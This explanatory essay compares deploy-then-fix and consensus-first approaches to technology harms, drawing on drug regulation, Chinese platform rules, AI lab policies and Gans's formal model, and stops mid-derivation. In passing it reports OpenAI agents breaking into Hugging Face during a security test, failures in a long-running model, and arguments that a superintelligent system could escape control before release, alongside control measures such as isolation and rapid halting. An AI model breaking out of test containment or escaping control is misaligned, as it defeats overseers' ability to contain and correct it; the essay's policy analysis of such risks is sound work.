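# Deploy-then-fix and consensus-first approaches to new technology, and their record on harms

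## Two approaches to unknown harms, and how to time a correction

New technologies often cause harms that nobody foresaw. Developers and governments handle this possibility in two broad ways. Under deploy-then-fix, a developer releases a technology before anyone understands its harms well, and corrects them as use reveals them. Under consensus-first, the developer holds the technology back until a defined group, which may be experts, regulators or the public, broadly agrees that people may use it. Social networks developed under deploy-then-fix, while a new medicine normally reaches pharmacies only after a regulator approves it for sale.

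Supporters of early release argue that real use exposes problems sooner than study does, and that developers can then fix them quickly. People who favour waiting reply that fixes tend to come after many people have been harmed, and are sometimes impossible. These claims about timing can be checked against dated records, which exist for social media, gene editing, driverless cars and AI systems.

### Permissive and protective regulation, and the ground between

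Most developed countries use both approaches, each in its own industries. The legal scholars Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, call the corresponding regimes permissive and protective. Under the permissive regime, which is the default, an inventor may offer an invention to anyone willing to adopt it, and the authorities step in if it turns out to do harm. A protective regime is an exception that a legislature creates for a field such as medicines or commercial aircraft. The law defines the field, forbids sale without prior authorisation, sets criteria (for a drug, safety, efficacy and consistent quality) and requires the firm to produce test results that meet them. Protective regulators would rather block some good inventions (Type I errors, in Larouche and Yu's terms) than let a harmful one through (a Type II error). Permissive regulators have the opposite preference.

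The European Union has good reason to require drug companies to keep monitoring their products for harm after authorisation and launch. Some 25 years ago, specialists extrapolated from American data and estimated that adverse reactions to medicines killed about 197,000 people a year in the EU. That figure includes reactions doctors already knew about, so it does not measure what the trials missed.

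Even in permissive regimes, general law applies, and the threat of lawsuits gives firms a reason to take care before release. The digital sector was again an exception. Product liability rules did not cover online services, and around the turn of the century American and European law gave online intermediaries broad immunity for what their users posted, which the EU has since cut back. Social networks therefore practised deploy-then-fix largely without the threat of lawsuits, one of its main correctives. Larouche and Yu add that the permissive regime depends on competition, because people's willingness to adopt a product is weak evidence that the product is acceptable if their only alternative is to go without.

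Staged release falls between deploy-then-fix and consensus-first. A developer gives access first to a few users, then to more, and decides at each stage whether to continue. Drug trials work this way within a protective regime. *Technology Governance*, a discussion of gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), reports the recommendation that researchers set their criteria for moving to the next phase in advance. It also notes that the recommendations prescribe a process but not what a drive must achieve to pass. Without such a standard, the process may not stop any drive. The law review article *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which agencies impose a temporary moratorium and use the time to organise experiments on the risks. The article applies this to fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. AI labs use a version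 of staged release called iterative deployment, in which they release a series of systems and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer.

A technology's place on this range depends on how many people it has reached when someone first has to decide whether to continue, and on who makes that decision. A company that releases a product to a thousand testers and judges the results alone is closer to deploy-then-fix than a company that runs the same test under a regulator's supervision.

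Larouche and Yu think neither regime suits AI. They argue that its risks exceed those of social networks and that authorities know too little to examine such fast-changing systems before release. They prefer what they call responsible innovation, in which firms, authorities and other groups discuss an invention's likely effects while it is still being developed. They see elements of this approach in the EU's AI Act, but concede that it needs firms willing to talk frankly and authorities with enough expertise to respond.

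### The Collingridge dilemma

Any choice on this range runs into a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People could still control a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). He argued that this happens because the technology has by then become part of the economic and social fabric (quoted in Thierer, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

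According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, early knowledge is poor because young technologies keep changing and their effects become evident only once people deploy them at scale. Control over the technology weakens later, partly for political reasons. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* observes that by the time an agency can justify a rule, the new industry has the influence to defeat it.

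Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and undo, a quality he called corrigibility, rather than follow a fixed rule about whether to wait. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite his dilemma but neglect his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and making performance less sensitive to error. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few very large plants. Genus and Stirling also note that experience with similar decisions may help people avoid big mistakes before anyone has experience operating a new technology. This is the main reason to consult the history of older technologies when making decisions about AI.

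### Precaution and permission

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on incomplete knowledge. It generally holds that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it. Governments endorsed a weak version in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under its Principle 15, where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

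Strong versions of the precautionary principle require the developer to prove safety. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), gives several examples. In 1998, scientists, officials, lawyers and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin declared that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. In 2002, the president of the environmental organisation Friends of the Earth went further, telling a US Senate subcommittee that risky activities should stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Milder versions include a requirement to use the best available safety technology.

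A company that releases early can still follow the weak form by responding to the first serious evidence of harm without waiting for proof. The strong form applies before release and is effectively a consensus-first approach.

Its opposite is permissionless innovation, which holds that the law should generally allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Thierer, 2022) argues that advance restrictions prevent the trial and error through which designers improve their products, and also miss harms that nobody predicted. Thierer would instead use lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law to address harms after they occur. But Thierer accepts precaution as the right default for autonomous weapons, and more generally where harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life.

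### Learning from error, and the errors that teach too late

Much of the case for early release goes back to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, attacked the demand that no trial should begin without a guarantee against error. Wildavsky gave three reasons. First, people learn which dangers are real mainly by encountering them, so with fewer trials, more mistakes stay hidden. Second, far more harms are possible than ever occur, so ruling out each one in advance is ruinously expensive. Third, money spent on anticipation can't be used to respond to the unexpected, so a society that guards against everything it can imagine may cope badly with harms it didn't foresee. Wildavsky called the capacity to recover resilience, and wanted a balance between resilience and anticipation. Wildavsky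 developed the theory in the book *Searching for Safety*, which favours resilience but accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

The best reply accepts that people can learn by trial and error, but only if someone survives the error, notices it and can still change course. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error shaped human attitudes to risk through disasters that have occurred many times, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. A disaster that permanently damaged civilisation would leave no chance to try again. Wildavsky had conceded the principle a year before the letter, writing with Weiner in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that where the slightest error could grow into catastrophe, people need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from. The remaining dispute is over how many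 technologies pose that danger.

Even for survivable harms, the historical record is hard to interpret. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why toxic chemicals and nuclear power had produced no civilian catastrophe in the United States, and whether luck or deliberate protection explained this. If protection did, the trials that Wildavsky admired took place with safeguards already in place. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, raises an ethical difficulty as well, comparing the release of a new technology to a medical experiment because both expose people to unknown hazards. Medical researchers must tell their subjects about the risks and obtain consent, but the first users of a new product have often had neither protection.

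Sunstein raises a different objection to strong precaution: it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A regulator who demands long trials protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. Sunstein also gives the example of a US proposal to lower the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and a little over a hundred lives annually. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close small water companies and drive households to private wells with more arsenic. In Sunstein's view, people who apply strong precaution get an answer only because they look at one of the risks and ignore the rest.

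Several defences against this objection fail. The philosopher Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that requiring a minimum level of evidence for a harm does not help if the evidence for the precaution's own side effects also meets it. Another defence restricts the principle to cases where the probabilities are unknown, the precaution has only minor drawbacks and is sure to avert a catastrophe, and every alternative might lead to one. Almost any decision rule would lead to the same choice in those cases, so the principle adds nothing.

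Steel's own answer is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that the same version would also rule out. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test. Suppose a rule bans anything that, on some scientific evidence, might cause serious harm. If there is similar evidence that banning a new drug would cause deaths, the rule can't justify the ban. The regulator must then require stronger evidence of harm before acting, or choose a milder step, such as conditional approval with close monitoring. The principle can still justify precautions on these terms, but it no longer automatically favors waiting.

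Whether to wait therefore depends on how soon each technology's harms are discovered, how much damage they do before then, and what people lose by going without the technology.

### Five dates and two lags

Five dates make cases from different fields comparable. First exposure is when people, whether customers, bystanders or trial participants, first come into contact with the source of a harm. The first credible warning comes next, and it must be evidence that a competent outsider could check. Acknowledgement follows when someone able to act accepts that the problem is real. Correction is when someone with the power to do so changes or withdraws the technology. A verified correction requires later evidence that the change reduced the harm.

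Detection lag is the time from first exposure to the first credible warning. Response lag is the time from that warning to the correction. If a company has sound internal evidence before the public does, the warning dates from that evidence, and any delay in disclosing it counts towards the response lag.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells a headband that shines light on closed eyelids to help people sleep. The headband injures the eyes of one user in 2,000 soon after they start using it.

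| Date | Event | Users so far | Injured so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | First exposure: sales begin | 0 | 0 |
| July 2021 | First credible warning: an eye clinic publishes a series of cases | 40,000 | 20 |
| March 2022 | Acknowledgement: the company accepts the finding | 120,000 | 60 |
| July 2023 | Correction: the company dims the light in every headband | 400,000 | 200 |
| July 2024 | Verified correction: a follow-up study finds no new injuries among later buyers | 600,000 | 200 |

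The detection lag is 18 months and the response lag is 24 months. Sales kept growing after the warning, so 180 of the 200 injuries occurred during the response lag, even though it is only six months longer.

A trial before launch might not have done better. With 500 participants, the chance of seeing at least one injury is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^500, or about 22 per cent. A trial would need roughly 6,000 participants to raise that chance to 95 per cent. A staged release to 6,000 buyers, with eye examinations, would injure three people on average and would probably reveal the problem. The example supports both Wildavsky's point about foresight and the case for limiting how many people are exposed before a harm is found.

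A record of harms should therefore include not only how quickly each correction came, but also how many people were exposed before it and how reversible the technology was. Reversibility is how far people can withdraw a technology already in use and undo its effects. Engineers can rewrite flight-control software, for example, but they cannot undo deaths from a crash. Larouche and Yu discuss the Boeing 737 Max, on which investigators linked two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, to such software.

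The third consideration is false alarms, which are restrictions imposed for a harm that later evidence shows was absent or negligible. A regulator who bans everything at the first rumour of harm will have a short response lag but may do a great deal of damage. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the cost and delay of American drug regulation could themselves increase illness and death.

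Under a consensus-first approach, a warning may come before anyone is exposed, which makes the detection lag negative, and a harm that never happens has no date. Under either approach, undiscovered harms are missing from the count, so a technology with poor monitoring can appear safer than one with good monitoring.

No single kind of evidence supplies all of this. Statements by AI labs, Chinese platform firms and their critics show what each side promises to do and when. Formal models can show under what conditions learning from use works better than waiting, but not whether those conditions hold. Laboratory work and clinical trials of gene editing can reveal harms while few people are exposed, and experiments on social media can separate a platform's effects from other changes in its users' lives. For driverless cars, crash counts and recalls give unusually exact dates for warnings and repairs.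 Incident records of AI systems show which failures people noticed and reported, but do not give a reliable failure rate. Company documents and court evidence can establish what a social media firm knew before the public did. Attempts to reach a consensus on embryo editing before anyone had done it are a test of whether consensus can restrain a person determined to go ahead. Comparisons between countries and between technologies can show what is lost by waiting, including through false alarms, which a list of disasters leaves out.

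## What AI labs, Chinese platform firms and their critics say about timing

Policy documents and public statements are evidence of what an organisation intends. If a lab promises to stop when a danger appears, only its later conduct can show whether it stopped in time. The documents still matter because organisations use them to commit to an order of events and often to specify who will judge whether a technology is safe enough. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI labs, changed their positions somewhat on both points between early 2025 and late 2026.

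### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI set out its case for iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. The argument starts from a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one jump, from systems that solved toy problems to one that could change the world. A lab that expects such a jump can only practice for it, by treating today's weak systems with more caution than their abilities justify. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

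If progress is continuous in this way, OpenAI argues, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Real use reveals threats that laboratory work misses, and the lab uses what it learns to design the next safeguards. Society also gets time to adjust to each improvement, and people enjoy the benefits sooner. The company concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

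The argument depends on successive systems being similar enough for lessons to carry over. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted this when he spoke to Nolan (2025) for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He said that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and small changes, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. It went further in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* cited "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" in explaining why AI is harder to certify than aircraft or nuclear plants. If each level brings complexity that the last one lacked, the current system is a weaker guide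 to the next than the 2025 argument requires.

Giving society time to adapt is a separate matter, because it depends on how fast capabilities improve. Small, regular improvements could still outpace schools, courts and regulators if one came every few weeks.

OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case, it says it could test the model in a secure setting, deploy it in a constrained environment, give access only to trusted users, or release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

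Critics thought the company was still leaving too many problems to be discovered after release. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully dealt with them. He called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus saw it as an excuse to skip proper testing in isolation before release. Their objection is strongest for harms that a competent test would have found. OpenAI's case rests mainly on harms that appear only when millions of people use a system in ways its designers never imagined, where the objection is weaker.

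### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of its older thinking is GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, citing the danger of malicious use. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI attributes the decision to its belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, which had led it to treat weak systems with disproportionate caution.

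Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped plan the GPT-2 release, called this a rewriting of history. According to Nolan, he said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He added that none of that depended on expecting a sudden jump.

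The release dates support Brundage's account. GPT-2 was a staged release in the ordinary sense. OpenAI released the smallest of four versions in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the company and its outside partners studied in that time: how credible readers found the model's text, whether extremists could adapt it for propaganda, and how well software could detect its output.

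When OpenAI released the full model, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The concern about GPT-2 was therefore plausibly a false alarm, though it did little damage, since other researchers waited about nine months for a model of modest ability. It is harder to say whether the caution was a mistake, because some precautions against uncertain harms should be expected to prove unnecessary, and OpenAI could not have known in February what it had learned by November.

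Brundage was more worried about the lesson OpenAI might draw. He thought the statement treated concerns as alarmist and implied that a lab should keep releasing unless it has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Strong precaution instead puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI does not state such a rule, and elsewhere in the text it says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But if OpenAI remembers its past caution only as a mistake, it will find it harder to be cautious again.

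### DeepMind's exception for severe harms

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gave a more divided answer in April 2025. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues accept that developers can handle most risks of a new technology by watching for harms as people use it and responding, which they call "observe and mitigate". They make an exception for harms severe enough to significantly damage humanity as a whole. They argue that developers must prepare for these in advance, even though clear evidence of the danger may not exist yet, because waiting to observe such harms would be unacceptable.

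The DeepMind researchers also rely on continuity, but they define it more narrowly than OpenAI does. They assume that capabilities will not jump without a comparable increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort. They do not assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time, because AI may speed up AI research. A lab could then test its safety methods on each successive system, as OpenAI hopes to, and still have very little time between systems.

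Wildavsky and Thierer, who defend early release, make much the same exception, so the two camps are closer in principle than in their slogans. In practice, a lab has to decide whether a harm is minor or severe before anyone has seen it. Treating a minor harm as severe loses the lab time, but treating a severe harm as minor is far worse, because the lab may discover its mistake from the damage.

### Checks before release at OpenAI

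OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks without supervision. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access, and they saw kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, gave users more control, and then restored limited access. It wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

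In this episode, use revealed failures that tests had missed, but the users were a few of OpenAI's own employees. A public release would presumably have revealed the same failures after exposing many more people to them, so the episode is better evidence for staged release than for early release to everyone.

In September 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, OpenAI proposed moving the safety decision earlier, into training. It said a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an aspiration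 and offered initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, turned this into a series of stages, with a review before each new one. During research, models stay in isolated environments without live internet access, and the company can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff can use it, and then monitors its behaviour closely. Before releasing the model to the public, the company adds protections against large-scale misuse. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), so OpenAI now also monitors every internal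 use in which a model can operate tools.

A halt within 35 seconds of the order would be an extremely short response lag, but it would not shorten the time a person or a monitor needs to notice that something is wrong.

### Anthropic's delay and the argument over its effect

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has gone further than OpenAI in arguing that labs should slow down. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. On 30 November he announced three steps that Anthropic was taking alone.

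Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he could extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model in research to make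 future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed a law setting the period at 60 to 90 days.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland (2026), who reported the figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought it slightly too low. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, so the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so its results illustrate the group's assumptions but do not independently confirm them.

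| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The gains are modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland's figures also assume the rule lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, and the 60-to-90-day estimates assume it applies to every small improvement.

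These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, whereas Amodei's stated purpose was to make one model safer and harder to steal. Six weeks could be enough to close a security hole even if the pause delayed dangerous AI by only three days. Amodei also considers six weeks substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic gave anything up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan 2026) reported that the company's shares rose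 on the news, so investors do not seem to have minded.

Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland disagrees about how long the safety work will take. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. He would resume, slowly, only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

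In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, then revised this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He thinks the driver should stop. Häggström assumes there is a precipice nearby, while Amodei assumes a careful driver can find the road, and neither can show in advance that he is right.

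### Fast release and sudden correction in China

Chinese platform firms practised a version of deploy-then-fix long before the AI labs named it. Ma Huateng, co-founder of Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, described his method in a 2012 open letter to the company's partners. Good products often start out imperfect, he wrote, and the market leaves teams little time to perfect them. He advised working in small, quick steps, and said that a team that found and fixed one or two small problems every day would have a polished product in less than a year.

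Ma was writing about product faults, which users report at once. Small steps suit these faults because each change is easy to reverse. They are less suited to harms that build up slowly, or that fall on people who do not use the product and so never complain to the firm.

Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, made a similar case for speed when he presented the chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023. He admitted it was not perfect and said Baidu was launching it because of market demand. Only invited users could try it at first.

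In April 2018, Chinese regulators permanently closed Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance, for vulgar content. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology saying the company had put too much weight on technology. He promised to increase its staff of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. ByteDance acted quickly, but it was responding to official disapproval, and neither the closure nor the apology established how much harm the jokes had done.

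The legal scholar Angela Zhang (2024) explains this pattern in *High Wire*, a book on how China regulates its technology companies. In her account, China's top leaders want growth and innovation, and they leave supervision to agencies that have little reason to obstruct successful firms. The firms also lobby, and news of trouble is slow to reach the top, so tolerance can last for years. When a crisis or public anger gets the leaders' attention, they signal a change of course, and agencies compete to show their zeal. The agencies tend to go too far because courts and other institutions do little to restrain them. The leaders then ease off because of the economic damage, and the cycle can begin again.

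Her main example is the campaign of 2020 to 2022. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power, and other agencies soon acted on data security, private tutoring and minors' gaming. In March 2022, with technology shares falling sharply, Vice Premier Liu He promised to finish the campaign soon and make regulation more predictable.

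Zhang's model implies that officials may leave a known problem alone for years and then act on it within days. Acting so fast leaves officials little time to check whether a restriction is proportionate, which makes false alarms more likely. Firms cannot easily plan for either phase, and they have some reason to grow as much as they can while the tolerance lasts.

Chinese officials intervene before the release of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, so the rules for it do not fully fit this pattern. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, the provider of a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Once it had approval, Baidu opened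 Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, more than five months after Li had presented it.

A technical standard issued in February 2024 required firms to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political subversion to discrimination and inaccuracy. At least 90 per cent of a sample of answers had to be acceptable, and a chatbot had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. The standard also capped refusals of harmless questions at 5 per cent, so that a firm could not pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

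This is a consensus-first approach in which only the state has to agree. It applies to a limited set of harms and does not cover research or products that firms do not offer to the public in China. After release, the rules rely on correction. An April 2023 draft would have given providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat prohibited output. The final text requires prompt action but sets no deadline.

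In a later article, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zhang argues that the rules offer the public little protection and mainly signal official support for the industry. She expects this leniency to help Chinese firms in the short term but warns that regulation may lag behind the technology until accidents happen. A check before release can strictly limit what a chatbot says about politics and still leave users to discover most other harms.

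### Proposals to agree first

The clearest consensus-first proposal for AI is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

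The proposal is narrower than a general demand to halt AI, because it covers only systems that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It is stricter than drug regulation, which lets companies make a new medicine and test it on volunteers, because the signatories would ban development itself. They argue that a system able to escape human control could do so before anyone released it. OpenAI's agents, though far from superintelligent, reached outside systems during an internal test, which makes it harder to assume that danger begins at release.

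A ban on development makes the required consensus harder to reach. Scientists usually agree that something is safe after testing it, but they could not test a system that no one was allowed to build. They would have to rely on theory, weaker systems and methods for inspecting AI models. Supporters can reply that this difficulty justifies the ban, because building a stronger system would be a gamble if weaker ones cannot provide enough evidence. But the ban also rules out learning from a small, contained trial, which is how medicine deals with the same problem.

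On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay came out, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement among states, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

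The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep development banned until there is agreement, whereas the British plan lets labs continue while governments negotiate. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in December 2026 in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. Seeking consensus on restrictions first can therefore let development continue for as long as the talks last.

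Some lab employees want governments to develop ways to slow AI development before anyone decides to use them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them warn that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They write that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the technical and political tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. OpenAI has since backed pacing too, but its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends adopting "consensus safeguards today", learning from experience and tightening the rules as capabilities grow. This approach applies iterative deployment to law, and it works only if legislators can revise rules about as fast as labs release models.

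### Who judges the lessons, and who counts towards a consensus

Under iterative deployment, the company that profits from a release has usually also decided what lessons to draw from it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership reject its recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. In the July 2026 episode, OpenAI's staff found failures in the long-running model, and the company took them as support for iterative deployment. This did not test the approach, because the company could also have counted an absence of failures in its favor, as evidence that the model was safe to deploy.

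A lab can make the test real by announcing in advance which findings would make it stop, slow down or return to an earlier stage, much as the gene drive recommendations ask researchers to do. OpenAI's capability thresholds partly do this by tying certain abilities to required safeguards. But "sufficiently minimised" is still a judgement, and so is Amodei's being "satisfied" by January.

In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes arrangements for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators may notice a warning sooner and make it harder for a company to ignore, but they cannot block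 a release. Amodei would give the government that power, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have it, but expects its decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials could measure without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

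Advocates of consensus also leave questions unanswered. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not say which scientists count, how many must agree for the consensus to be broad, or who would announce it. The people who know most about frontier models often work for the labs and have a financial interest in the answer. Including them would let the companies influence the verdict, but much of the expertise would be lost without them. A small group of determined opponents might also prevent agreement indefinitely if "broad" came to mean nearly unanimous.

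The statement also does not specify which public has to agree. The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside it, in which 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. This suggests that the present race lacks popular support in the United States, where most of the leading labs are. But the institute campaigns for the ban, and its poll did not survey people elsewhere, who would bear the same risks. The Manchester Compact would count governments instead. This makes clear who takes part, but leaves each government to speak for its public.

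These gaps favour different sides. A lab can keep releasing models if nobody has defined what would count as a warning. Without a definition of agreement, a ban can last indefinitely, or a treaty can remain under discussion while the technology spreads.

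## What formal models predict about learning from use

Some economic models assume that people learn about a technology's harms only by using it, while others assume that study or the passage of time is enough. Switching from one assumption to the other can reverse the advice on whether to deploy early or wait. That advice also depends heavily on whether society can stop using a technology that turns out to be harmful.

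### Gans's two-period model

Gans (2024) built the simplest of these models in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. A planner chooses what share of society, x, uses AI in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b, so a planner who knew of the harm would set x to zero. The planner initially believes AI is harmful with probability µ, and multiplies second-period payoffs by a discount factor δ because later payoffs count for less.

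The crucial assumption is that, if AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period equals the share of society using it. The planner is then certain to discover the harm in that period if everyone uses AI, and cannot discover it if no one does.

In an example with b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who could never learn would adopt AI if the benefit, b, exceeded the expected damage, µd, which means whenever the probability of harm, µ, was below b/d, or 0.25.

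Now let the planner learn, and suppose that adoption is reversible. Full adoption yields an expected b − µd in the first period, after which the planner knows the truth. With probability 1 − µ AI is safe, and society goes on using it and gains b. With probability µ it is harmful, and society stops and gains nothing. The total is

b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

Collecting the terms in µ gives (1 + δ)b − µ(d + δb), which is positive when

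µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

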